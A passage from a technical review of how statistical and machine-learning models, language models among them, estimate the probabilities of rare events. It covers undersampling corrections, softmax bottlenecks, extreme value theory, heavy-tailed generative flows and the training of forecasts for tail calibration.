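In simulations with 100 examples and 200 features, the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies (the calibration error) also grew as the rare class became rarer, and the rare class's probabilities became more inflated. However, some of this inflation comes from the set-up. Before measuring calibration, Lyu and colleagues shifted the decision boundary so that the classifier made errors equally often in both classes, which removes the base rate from the scores. For a rare class of 1%, this shift alone would multiply a correct classifier's odds for that class by 99. They also proved that the mean squared error of the probabilities rises with rarity, but they showed the rise in calibration error only in simulations.

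### What rebalancing does to a probability

Developers shift the boundary because a classifier can do well overall by ignoring the rare class. Without the shift, the error rate on that class in these simulations rose towards 100% as the class became rarer. A more common remedy is to rebalance the training data, for example by undersampling, which keeps every rare example and only a random fraction $\beta$ of the common ones.

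This changes the probabilities in a predictable way. Suppose that cases with certain features belong to the rare class with true probability $p$. Rare and common cases with those features then occur in the ratio $p : (1-p)$. After undersampling, the ratio is $p : \beta(1-p)$. A model that learns the reduced data perfectly will output a probability $p_s$ with

$$\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} = \frac{p}{\beta(1-p)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,\frac{p_s}{1-p_s}.$$

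In words, the true odds are $\beta$ times the model's odds. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\beta p_s}{\beta p_s + 1 - p_s}.$$

For example, suppose a company has records of a million card payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and keeps one in a thousand of the legitimate ones. The model then trains on about 1,000 payments of each kind, and it gives a probability of 0.5 to a payment whose features don't favor either class. With $\beta = 0.001$, the correction multiplies the odds of 1 by 0.001, which gives a corrected probability of about 0.1%, the base rate. An output of 0.9 becomes 0.9%, and an output of 0.99 becomes 9%. In logits, the correction subtracts 6.9 from the gap between the two classes. The same formula corrects the inflated probabilities that result from counting every fraud 1,000 times in the log loss.

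The correction is exact only if the model's output is right for the rebalanced data, and it can magnify small errors. For example, it turns outputs of 98% and 99% into 4.7% and 9%.

### When the correction fails

*Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) tests the formula on wildfires and credits it to a 2015 paper by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. The data divide the Lac La Biche region of Alberta into squares of 10 by 10 kilometres and record whether people started a fire in each square on each day. Fires occurred in 0.06% of the training cases. The models were random forests, each of which averages the outputs of 500 decision trees. The researchers trained them on data from 1996 to 2011, keeping only 1% to 10% of the cases without fires. They then corrected the outputs with the formula and added them up to predict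 the number of fires from 2012 to 2016.

The predicted total varied with the sampling fraction and the forest's internal settings, and the largest prediction was over 40% higher than the smallest. If the correction worked, neither should have affected the total much. When the researchers kept only one in a thousand of the cases without a fire, some forests predicted more than twice as many fires as occurred, and the paper does not explain why.

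They did explain part of the smaller discrepancy using simulated data. A forest has a setting for how many features each tree considers when it splits the data. In a simulation with $\beta = 0.03$, the highest output was 0.984 for a forest that considered ten features and 0.952 for one that considered two. The correction changed these to 0.649 and 0.373. The two forests' average outputs were almost the same before the correction but differed by 4.9% after it. Single decision trees trained on unbalanced simulated data also overestimated the rare class, by up to 23%, and the formula doesn't remove that kind of error.

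How well the formula works also depends on how the developer rebalances the data. A popular alternative to undersampling is SMOTE, which creates artificial rare examples at random points on the lines between real ones. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared several methods on five public datasets, in which the common class was between 1.9 and 70 times as large as the rare one. SMOTE raised the average calibration error from 0.052 to 0.061. Liu then applied the formula for a changed base rate to one type of tree-based model trained with SMOTE. This did not reduce the calibration error, which went from 0.090 to 0.096, probably because SMOTE changes what the rare examples look like as well as how many there are, though Liu calls this explanation a hypothesis.

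Undersampling harmed calibration much more. On a dataset with 34 rare cases among 2,417, it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of this increase to the small training set, about 50 examples, because a control model trained on a random sample of that size did equally badly. But the control sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of a false base rate. A model trained on equal numbers of both classes will give many cases a probability near one half, and when only 1.4% of cases are positive, that alone could produce an error of about 0.4.

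Recalibration on held-out data did work. The developer sets aside some cases with their natural base rate and fits a curve that converts the model's outputs into observed frequencies. For the same model trained with SMOTE, isotonic regression, which fits a flexible curve that can only rise, cut the error from 0.090 to 0.026. Phelps and colleagues also recommend this kind of method for forests. For very rare events, though, the held-out data contain too few events to estimate probabilities reliably. Isotonic regression gives a probability of exactly zero to the lowest group of outputs if no event occurred in it, and 34 rare cases can't support a probability of one in ten thousand.

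All this evidence comes from tree-based models, and Liu warns that neural networks may behave differently. The derivation doesn't depend on the type of model, so undersampling should inflate a network's probabilities too. Whether the formula then corrects them depends on how well the network fits the reduced data. The overfitting that Lyu and colleagues describe suggests networks often fit the rare class badly.

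Researchers on unbalanced data seldom check any of this, because they usually judge a method by how well it finds rare cases. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers and audited the evaluation design of the 71 empirical ones. New methods beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner in the papers that proposed them. But the independent studies in the review found that the gains shrink with strong models and that resampling damages calibration. The reviewers recommend that such studies routinely assess calibration. They also estimate that in 37% of applications, researchers resample the whole dataset before splitting off a test set. This gives the test set the same artificial base rate as the training set, so inflated probabilities can look perfectly calibrated.

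### Rare sentences with known probabilities

Language models have a different problem, because rare outcomes make up much of the text they model. A standard estimate of the probability that the next item will be new is the share of items so far that have occurred exactly once. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) applied this estimate to text from the web. For sequences of three or more words, the probability that the next sequence would be new was still substantial after ten million sequences. A language model therefore often has to assign probabilities to sequences it has never seen.

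Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun and colleagues made a language in which they could calculate it. They trained a medium-sized version of GPT-2, a language model design that OpenAI published in 2019, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated whatever it generated as the language. In this language, the sentence "so what's going to happen?" has a probability of about one in 36 million. They then trained new models on a million sentences sampled from the language. Some had the same design as the original model, which should have made the task easier, and one used an older design, the LSTM. They compared each model's probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 new sentences.

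The models gave most of these sentences too low a probability, and the rarer the sentence was, the larger the error. The first of these results was inevitable. If $p_L$ is the true probability of a sentence and $p_M$ the model's, then the average error over sentences $x$ from the language is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_L}\bigl[\ln p_M(x) - \ln p_L(x)\bigr] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(p_L \,\|\, p_M) \le 0.$$

The quantity on the right, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. Every imperfect model therefore underestimates the probability of real sentences on average, because any probability it gives to other strings of words leaves less for the real ones. The informative result is that the error grew with rarity. Rare sentences are usually longer, so small errors at each token have more chances to accumulate, but the errors on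 long sentences were larger than this accumulation would predict.

LeBrun and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same million sentences. After about five passes, its error on those sentences had fallen almost to zero, for rare and common ones alike, but its error on new sentences had not. They also trained models on 30 million sentences without repeats, and the errors shrank at first, then levelled off across most of the distribution.

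To find out which strings had received the missing probability, the researchers damaged the test sentences by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, up to 30 times per sentence, which produced 15 million strings. The model's probabilities were about right after some edits and much too high after more. They were also too high for strings of randomly chosen tokens. When a valid sentence and a damaged one were equally rare in the true language, the model therefore tended to rank the damaged one higher, an error that no recalibration curve can correct if it preserves the model's ranking.

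The errors were worse in languages that concentrated their probability on fewer sentences. This may matter for real languages, which LeBrun and colleagues suspect have more structure than their artificial ones. The experiment's measurements are now dated, since its largest models were versions of GPT-2 with well under a billion parameters. Later work has partly explained the errors and has found that the tails of much newer models' distributions contain both good and bad continuations.

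### The softmax bottleneck

Part of the explanation is the last step of a language model. The network summarises the text so far in a hidden vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, then multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token, to get the logits. In the smaller GPT-2 models, $h$ has roughly 700 to 1,200 numbers and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the model has to set 50,000 probabilities by varying only about a thousand numbers.

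Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* with a toy model that has three tokens and one adjustable number, $h$. The logits are $0.55h$, $0.71h$ and $0.29h$. At $h = 2.55$, the probabilities are 33%, 50% and 17%. To make the first two tokens equally likely, the model has to set $h$ to zero, which makes the third equally likely too. It therefore can't represent a sentence that is equally likely to continue with either of the first two tokens but almost never continues with the third.

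The same limit applies to full-sized models. A model's log probabilities form a table with a row for every token and a column for every possible preceding text. All the columns are combinations of at most $d+1$ basic patterns (in mathematical terms, the table has rank at most $d+1$). If the table of true log probabilities needs more patterns, training cannot make the model fit it exactly. Yang and colleagues, who described this "softmax bottleneck" in 2018, hypothesised that natural language does need more. Nobody can check this directly because the true probabilities are unknown.

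Finlayson and colleagues work out what a well-trained model would get right despite the bottleneck. Let $\hat p$ be the list of probabilities the model gives for the next token, and $p^*$ the true list. If training has found the hidden vector with the lowest expected log loss, then the slope of the loss at that point is zero, which means that

$$W^{\top}\hat p = W^{\top}p^*.$$

This is a set of $d$ equations for tens of thousands of unknown probabilities. Many possible true distributions satisfy it, so we can't identify the correct one from the model's output. Because log loss barely penalises errors in tiny probabilities, training mostly uses the available degrees of freedom to fit the likely tokens, and much of the misfit ends up among the unlikely ones.

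They also prove a limit on the size of the errors. Suppose a model never underestimates any token's log probability by more than $\delta$. Its probabilities sum to one, so it cannot overestimate any token's probability by more than $1 - e^{-\delta}$. With $\delta = 0.001$, no probability is too high by more than about 0.1 percentage points. This limit is useful for likely tokens but nearly useless for rare ones, since a token that should never occur could still get a probability of about one in a thousand.

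This result helps explain why developers often set every probability below some threshold to zero when generating text, and sample only from the remaining tokens. If the threshold is above the limit on overestimation, this removes every token whose true probability is zero, along with many that are merely rare. Discarding tokens can also give the generated text a different tail from the model's softmax output, because any text that needs a discarded token becomes impossible.

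Finlayson and colleagues built a sampling method as an alternative to a fixed threshold. It discards a token if at least one distribution gives that token a probability of zero while satisfying a simplified version of the equations and staying reasonably close to the model's output. They tested it on four sizes of GPT-2, using a score from 0 to 100 for how closely generated text resembles human text. With strict cut-offs, it beat a comparable threshold method at every size, scoring 89.6 to 87.1 on the largest model. The score also rose as they used more of the equations, which is evidence that the bottleneck causes some of the errors. But the practical gain was small, and with strict cut-offs human judges preferred the new method by only 48% to 47%. Language models and their hidden vectors have grown since GPT-2, but Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2023 that the vectors were still smaller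 than the vocabularies.

### How tiny errors add up

Very small errors in token probabilities can add up. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and gives each one 10⁻⁶ too much probability, the surplus is 5% of the total probability at every step. A 20-token passage then has a 64% chance of including at least one token from the surplus.

Raising the temperature, a setting that developers use to make text more varied, makes the surplus much larger. At temperature $T$, the system raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If 50,000 tokens are each a million times less likely than the most likely token at a temperature of 1, together they have 5% of its probability. At a temperature of 1.2, each is only 100,000 times less likely, and together they have half its probability. At a temperature of 2, together they have 50 times its probability.

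An early measurement of real tails comes from Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), who examined six publicly available machine translation systems in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*. For a range of thresholds, they added up all the token probabilities below the threshold and compared the total with the number of those tokens that were correct. This is a sound way to check a tail because it groups cases by forecast. Of the three systems in this comparison, the two older ones, which used LSTMs, gave the tail too little probability and the likely tokens too much. The third, a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, did the opposite.

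The training method probably explains the reversal. The Transformer's training target gave the correct token a probability of 0.9 and spread the other 0.1 over the rest of the vocabulary, which reduces overconfidence. A model that matches this target will overestimate nearly all unlikely tokens. So the Transformer's tail was too heavy by design, although it was the only one of the six systems that was not overconfident about its top choices. The experiment is too old to show how current models behave, but it shows that whether a model overestimates or underestimates unlikely tokens can depend on a single choice in training.

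Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied the tails of 14 more recent language models. They found that the probabilities of the top few tokens fall roughly exponentially with rank, while those of lower-ranked tokens fall much more slowly, roughly as a power of the rank. The researchers describe these curves as convenient approximations, so extrapolating from them to extremely rare tokens would be unreliable.

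The tail was also badly ordered. To decide whether a token was a valid continuation, the researchers had the model complete the text after it and asked another language model to judge the result. In a story-writing task with a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5, valid and invalid tokens were mixed together far down the ranking. The researchers then tested models of nine sizes from three families. For each, they set a cut-off at which 80% of the remaining tokens were valid and measured the share of all valid continuations that remained. This share was low and did not rise steadily with size. The judgements of validity are approximate, but the results agree with LeBrun and colleagues' finding that, in their artificial languages, models often ranked bad strings above good ones.

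Other tasks had known answers, so they needed no judge. When the researchers asked a small Olmo model for three random digits, it gave a few of the 1,000 possible answers probabilities orders of magnitude higher than the rest, though all should have been equally likely. When they asked a small Llama model to name a random US state, it ranked all the valid tokens at the top, but their probabilities were far from equal.

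### Improbable and impossible sentences

Language models can give a sentence about an impossible event a higher probability than one about a possible event, even when the difference is obvious to a reader. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tests models on pairs of sentences, one describing an unusual event and the other an impossible one. In one pair, the sentences differ in whether an explorer or a brake gives a car a parking ticket. A model is correct on a pair if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

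They tested 35 models on 154 pairs of English sentences, and also tested those trained on Mandarin on 57 Mandarin pairs. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The models did well when the possible event was typical, like a doctor discovering a cure. They did worst, with every model scoring at or below chance, when the possible event was unusual and involved a word unrelated to the rest of the sentence, while the impossible event involved a related word. The explorer and the brake are such a pair, since brakes have to do with cars.

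The researchers repeated the English tests on ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion adjustable numbers, at 20 points during training. Accuracy on the other comparisons generally improved with training. On the hardest one, it never rose above chance, whatever the model's size, and the larger models if anything got worse as training went on.

A statistical analysis of the English results found that models assigned higher probabilities to words that were related to the context, typical of the situation and common in general. These properties help predict the next word, but they are much less useful for judging whether an unusual event can happen, which is necessary for estimating the probability of a rare event. The study covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless object does something that requires a living being, and its sentence sets are small. It also measures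 the probability of text, and a model that assigns a higher probability to the sentence about the brake might still answer correctly if asked whether brakes can issue parking tickets.

### Training a model to match a distribution

Some of these errors may persist because ordinary training never rewards a model for getting a whole distribution right. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to do this directly. They asked models for one random number from a stated distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and spread, and adjusted the models until their answers followed that distribution more closely.

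The researchers compared two training methods. In the first, they calculated the correct probability of every next token. For example, the answer might be a whole number from 0 to 19, with every number equally likely and each digit a single token. Eleven of the 20 answers begin with "1", so the model should write "1" first with a probability of 55%. It should then either stop or add one of the ten digits, each with a probability of one in eleven. In the second method, they drew random numbers from the distribution and trained the model to write them. This took about ten times as many training steps but didn't require calculating token probabilities.

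The experiment covered 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on 24 families of distributions and kept 12 others for testing. For each test request, they drew 1,000 answers and measured the average distance the answers would have to move to match the stated distribution, relative to that distribution's width. Both methods typically reduced this error by a factor of two to four, including on the 12 families kept for testing. The models also gave more varied answers to requests in ordinary language. When asked for a random city or animal, they spread most of their probability over 10 to 100 times as many first tokens as before. Some models got worse at arithmetic.

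The results show that a language model's poor calibration partly results from what developers train it to do, and that some of the improvement carries over to new tasks. But the results do not cover extreme tails. For a continuous distribution, the researchers cut off the range at both ends and assigned all the probability beyond the limits to the outermost values, so the models learned that more extreme numbers never occur. The test would have revealed little about the consequences, because 1,000 answers are too few to check events that rare.

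## Can extreme value theory extend a model beyond its data?

Fifty years of river levels may not include a flood as high as the one a new dam has to withstand, so a model trained on them may have no example of one. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest values of a sample and extrapolates beyond them. Its formula for the missing part of the distribution has two parameters, which an analyst can estimate from more moderate extremes.

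### From maxima to excesses

Let $M_n$ be the largest of $n$ independent values from the same distribution. It tends to grow with $n$, so statisticians subtract a number $b_n$ and divide by a positive number $a_n$ to keep it in a fixed range. If the rescaled maximum settles down to a distribution that isn't concentrated on a single value, then a suitable choice of $a_n$ and $b_n$ gives

$$P\!\left(\frac{M_n - b_n}{a_n} \le x\right) \to \exp\!\left(-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right).$$

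The sign of the shape parameter $\xi$ separates three types of tail. If $\xi$ is positive (the Fréchet type), the chance of exceeding $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-1/\xi}$, a power of $x$. Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails, is of this type. If $\xi$ is zero (the Gumbel type), the limit becomes $\exp(-e^{-x})$. This type includes the normal, exponential and log-normal distributions, whose tails fall faster than any power. Jones and colleagues assume this type when they forecast rare language model behaviours. If $\xi$ is negative (the Weibull type), the outcome has an upper bound.

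Maxima use only one value from each batch of data, but the same limit also describes every value above a high threshold. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a single value is at most $x$. For high $x$, the chance that all $n$ values stay below it is $F(x)^n \approx e^{-n(1-F(x))}$. Setting this equal to the limit above gives

$$1 - F(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x-b_n}{a_n}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

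Dividing the value at $u+y$ by the value at a threshold $u$ removes $n$ and leaves

$$P(X > u+y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}, \qquad \sigma = a_n + \xi(u - b_n).$$

This is the generalised Pareto distribution. At $\xi = 0$ it becomes the exponential distribution, $e^{-y/\sigma}$. Hickling and Prangle (2024), in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, credit a 1975 paper by Pickands with the general result that if the rescaled excesses over a threshold converge to any non-trivial distribution as the threshold rises, they converge to this one. In practice, an analyst measures the fraction of the data above $u$, fits $\xi$ and $\sigma$ to the excesses, and multiplies that fraction by the fitted probability that an excess is larger than $y$.

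### What the extrapolation assumes

Extreme value theory requires comparable cases. If snowmelt causes most floods and hurricanes cause a few, a fit to the snowmelt floods can miss the hurricane floods. The cases must also not depend too strongly on each other. A storm that keeps a river high for four days produces four exceedances but only one flood, so analysts often keep just the peak of each cluster.

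The threshold must be high enough for the limit to be a good approximation, but low enough to leave some data above it. Even with the correct $\xi$, the approximation can be poor. Suppose an analyst knows that $\xi$ is zero for a normal distribution, sets the threshold at the 1% level, 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and uses the correct average excess of 0.34. The formula then gives a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ for exceeding five standard deviations, which is 13 times too high, because it holds $\sigma$ fixed while the scale of the excesses keeps shrinking further out. Hickling and Prangle note that the approximation should be good near the threshold, but that data far above it are too few to estimate how the scale changes.

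Finally, the tail has to keep the same shape beyond the data. A tail can become lighter. When a river overflows its banks, for example, the water spreads across the plain and its level may then rise much more slowly. A tail can also become heavier. The earlier mixture of an exponential distribution with one part in a million of a heavy-tailed one looks as if it has $\xi = 0$ down to probabilities of about one in 100 million, but its true $\xi$ is 0.5.

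### How much depends on the shape parameter

Suppose there is a 1% chance of passing the threshold, $\sigma$ is 1, and a disaster requires an excess of at least 10. If $\xi = 0.2$, the probability of disaster is $0.01 \times 3^{-5}$, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. If $\xi = 0$, it is $0.01 \times e^{-10}$, or about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 90 times smaller. If $\xi = -0.2$, the excess can never be more than 5, so the probability is zero.

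A few dozen exceedances are too few to distinguish these cases. When an analyst fits the formula by maximum likelihood to $k$ independent exceedances, the standard error of $\xi$ is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$. With 50 exceedances and a true $\xi$ of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.17, so a typical 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.53. Across that interval, the probability of disaster ranges from zero to about 3 in 10,000. Errors in $\sigma$ partly offset errors in $\xi$, but allowing for this lowers the top of the range only to about 2 in 10,000.

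Collecting 50 exceedances of a 1% threshold requires about 5,000 observations, or nearly 14 years of daily data. With 1,000 exceedances, which would take about 270 years, the range narrows to between 1.5 and 8 in 100,000. That would be precise enough to estimate the order of magnitude, but few datasets are that long, and conditions seldom stay comparable for centuries.

### The Lipschitz barrier

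Many newer models generate simulated outcomes instead of giving a formula for the distribution. A network $T$ turns random noise $Z$, usually from a normal distribution, into a simulated outcome $T(Z)$. The user then estimates the probability of an extreme event as the fraction of simulated outcomes that are extreme. Even with unlimited simulations, this estimate is correct only if $T(Z)$ has the right tail.

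Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved that a large class of networks cannot produce heavy tails from such noise. A map is Lipschitz if it never stretches the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor $L$. Noise is light-tailed if $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\|Z\|}]$ is finite for some positive $\lambda$, which means that its tail probabilities fall at least exponentially. The result has a short proof. A Lipschitz map satisfies $\|T(z)\| \le \|T(0)\| + L\|z\|$, and therefore

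$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{(\lambda/L)\|T(Z)\|}\bigr] \le e^{(\lambda/L)\|T(0)\|}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda\|Z\|}\bigr] < \infty.$$

So $T(Z)$ is light-tailed too. An outcome with positive $\xi$ is heavy-tailed, because its tail falls only as a power, and the expectation on the left would be infinite. The proof uses only the fact that the output grows at most linearly with the noise, so a larger network has the same limitation.

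The theorem applies to many normalizing flows, which are generative networks made of invertible steps. In an affine flow, each step multiplies a coordinate by a scale and adds a shift, both of which a network calculates from other coordinates. Jaini and colleagues showed that the output stays light-tailed if the scale is bounded and the shift is Lipschitz. This covers common versions of the flows Real-NVP, MAF and Glow. It does not cover Real-NVP and MAF when their scale is an unbounded exponential, as in their original formulas, but Jaini and colleagues found that this made training on heavy-tailed data unstable. In *Marginal Tail-Adaptive Normalizing Flows*, Laszkiewicz, Lederer and Fischer (2022) conclude that the theorem also applies to neural spline flows, which bend each coordinate more flexibly, because they are linear far from the centre.

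*Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (Engel, Lee and Stillman, 2026) extends the argument to diffusion models, which generate an outcome by removing noise in many small steps. If each step is Lipschitz, the final outcome is a Lipschitz function of all the noise used, with some constant $L$. If the noise is normal, any single output $X$ with median $m$ satisfies $P(|X-m|>t) \le 2e^{-t^2/2L^2}$.

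The theorem doesn't cover networks that output a distribution directly, such as classifiers and language models. For example, *DeepLévy* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trains a forecasting network to output the parameters of a mixture of Lévy stable distributions, most of which have power-law tails. The developer's choice of this family determines much of the tail's shape. The network's settings keep $\xi$ above 0.51 in every component, so every forecast has infinite variance regardless of the data.

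### When the barrier starts to matter

Jaini and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 samples from a two-dimensional Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. They used part of the sample to train a Real-NVP flow that transforms normal noise, and estimated $\xi$ for the distance from the centre. The estimates were 0.81 for the target and 0.15 for both the noise and the flow's output. These are well above the theoretical values of 0.5 for the target and 0 for the noise, but the matching estimates for the noise and the output still show that training had not made the tail heavier.

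The theorem concerns the tail infinitely far out, and Engel and colleagues concede that it has little relevance at the levels where banks usually measure risk. In the one-dimensional version of this target, the increasing map that turns normal noise into the t distribution has a slope of about 10 at the 1% level, 38 at one in a thousand and 1,700 at one in a million. A network can easily stretch its input tenfold, but a 1,700-fold stretch is much harder to learn, especially from a dataset with no examples at that level.

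### Heavy-tailed noise

As one remedy, Jaini and colleagues replaced the normal noise with heavier-tailed Student's t noise and adjusted its degrees of freedom during training. In the same experiment, the output's estimated $\xi$ rose to 0.80, almost equal to the target's 0.81.

Heavy-tailed noise can make the wrong outputs heavy-tailed. Laszkiewicz and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, an affine flow with heavy-tailed noise in every coordinate produces heavy tails in every coordinate. They therefore estimate each coordinate's tail first, give normal noise to the light-tailed coordinates, and prevent the heavy-tailed coordinates from influencing the light-tailed ones. Coordinates with different heavy tails cause a similar problem. Han, Hwang and Chang (2025) show in *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* that the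 heaviest tail dominates once a flow mixes the coordinates. If a layer adds a coordinate with $\xi = 0.5$ to one with $\xi = 0.2$, the sum has $\xi = 0.5$.

Heavy-tailed noise also makes training harder, because occasional enormous inputs produce enormous adjustments to the network. In *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026) examined this trade-off by deriving error bounds for two diffusion models, one with normal noise and one with heavy-tailed noise. In the heavy-tailed model, the error from starting with pure noise shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, but the training error can grow in proportion to that number. These bounds don't establish which model is more accurate, so the researchers also ran experiments.

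On two synthetic heavy-tailed datasets with 150 dimensions and 25,000 training examples, models with normal noise were competitive at reproducing the tails at the 1% level and better than the heavy-tailed models at one in 10,000. The researchers also ran the heavy-tailed models with the network's output set to zero. One of them produced nearly the same tail on the synthetic data as it did after training, so its apparent accuracy came mostly from the noise. On one-dimensional data on wildfire sizes, training clearly improved both heavy-tailed models.

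Heavy-tailed noise did not help with rare categories either. On a set of images in which the largest of 100 classes had ten times as many examples as the smallest, a standard diffusion model produced 56% of the expected share of rare-class images, while the two heavy-tailed models produced 11% and 6%. These differences are large, though each final model was trained only once, so small differences between methods mean little.

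### Changing the output instead

Hickling and Prangle keep the normal noise and add a final layer that isn't Lipschitz. For a positive input $z$, let $p$ be the probability that normal noise is further from zero than $z$ in either direction. Apart from a shift and a scale, the layer returns

$$R(z) = \frac{p^{-\xi} - 1}{\xi},$$

which is exactly the excess that a generalised Pareto variable with $\sigma = 1$ exceeds with probability $p$. With $\xi = 0.5$, an input of 2.58 ($p = 0.01$) becomes 18 and an input of 4.89 ($p = 10^{-6}$) becomes 1,998. No layer ever has to process the huge values, because they appear only at the end. In their experiments this beat existing methods, especially with many dimensions or very heavy tails. However, $\xi$ is now a parameter of the network, which has to learn it during training or take it from a separate estimate. Either way, it is as uncertain as before.

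*Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) uses a transformation that does not require an estimate of $\xi$. The method replaces each value $x$ with $\log(1+|x|)$, keeping the sign of $x$, trains an ordinary generative model on the result, and then reverses the transformation. The logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one. As the model gradually mixes the transformed data with noise, the weight $\alpha$ on the data falls from 1 to 0. In the original units, this changes a tail with shape $\xi$ into one with shape $\alpha\xi$, hence the name "tail annealing". In 2,880 runs with up to 100 dimensions, it was the only method tested that never diverged severely, and it beat specialised methods on measures of the tail.

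This is partly because taking logarithms reduces the slope the model needs. For the t distribution above, the required slope at the one-in-a-million level falls from about 1,700 to 2.5, and at one in a billion it is only about 3. But the barrier still applies to the logarithms. If the model is Lipschitz and starts from normal noise, the logarithms have at most a normal-type tail, so the final output has at most a log-normal tail, for which $\xi$ is zero. The method can therefore be accurate at every level needed in practice and still have the wrong $\xi$ in the limit.

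Engel and colleagues drop the requirement that the map from noise to data be continuous. Their method divides the noise into cells of equal probability, one for each training observation, and generates new points at or between the observations. It can reproduce jumps that a Lipschitz network could only approximate by stretching the noise. But it cannot produce a loss larger than the largest in the data, so it gives any such loss a probability of zero.

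### Flows that do learn heavy tails

Fassina, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions*, proved that normalizing flows can learn heavy-tailed distributions. This result is consistent with the barrier because it assumes, roughly, that the logarithm of the ratio between the true density and the model's density is light-tailed under the true distribution. For a Lipschitz flow with normal noise, this logarithm grows like the square of the outcome, so an outcome with a power-law tail violates the assumption. The theorem therefore shows that a flow can learn the rest of the distribution if it already has a suitable tail, but not that any flow can acquire one.

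Their experiment fits this reading. The target was a mixture of four t distributions with three degrees of freedom, and the flow's noise had the same degrees of freedom, so it already had the correct $\xi$ of 1/3. Adding normal noise to heavy-tailed data leaves the tail heavy, so a diffusion model that starts from normal noise starts with the wrong tail. The researchers used the flow as the starting point instead, which improved the tail substantially at levels down to one in 10,000. It also cut the error in the central part of the distribution from 0.074 to 0.014 at the lowest noise level tested, because the standard model had put the missing tail probability there.

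Other theorems cover diffusion models with normal noise and heavy-tailed data. Yu and Yu (2026), in *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets*, derived the best possible rates for learning the quantity that guides noise removal. Cherkaoui and colleagues built on this to bound the final error in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. Their bound is compatible with the barrier because total variation measures absolute differences, so a model can be within one in a million of the true distribution and still give a one-in-a-million event a probability of zero.

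### Training for tail calibration

A developer can also reward a model during training for getting moderate extremes right. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, added a penalty for poor tail calibration to the CRPS. The penalty combines the occurrence and severity checks from Allen and colleagues. Let $\hat O$ be the ratio from the occurrence check, and sort the $z$ values from the severity check, one for each of the $n_t$ outcomes above the threshold, from $z_{(1)}$ to $z_{(n_t)}$. The training loss is then

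$$\text{average CRPS} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\left|\hat O\, z_{(i)} - \frac{i}{n_t}\right|,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty, which is close to zero for a perfect forecast. When the researchers penalised only errors in severity, every other measure of performance became much worse.

The data were three-day wind forecasts from the UK Met Office for 124 weather stations. The researchers trained their models on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on data from January 2021 to March 2022. They set the threshold at 12.5 metres per second, roughly the 97.5th percentile. They compared a simple linear model, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a distribution, and a generative network. They trained each type of network 100 times.

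With the CRPS alone, the 100 copies of each network had almost the same average score and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. The copies differed only in the randomness of training. A developer who trains one network and checks only its CRPS would therefore not know whether its tail is well calibrated.

The table shows the change from adding either the penalty, with $\gamma = 5$, or the threshold-weighted CRPS. Positive numbers are improvements over training with the CRPS alone.

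| Model | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.77% |
| Linear model | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.09% |
| Distribution network | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.12% |
| Distribution network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.11% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −0.98% |
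| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.15% |

The linear model's 187% loss in overall calibration is large in relative terms because its calibration was good to begin with. In absolute terms, the model gained more in the tail than it lost overall. The penalty's average gain for the distribution network was small partly because some copies already had good tails, which the penalty could make slightly worse. On these results, the threshold-weighted CRPS seems the better default, since it improved the tail by 45% to 49% in every model while barely worsening CRPS.

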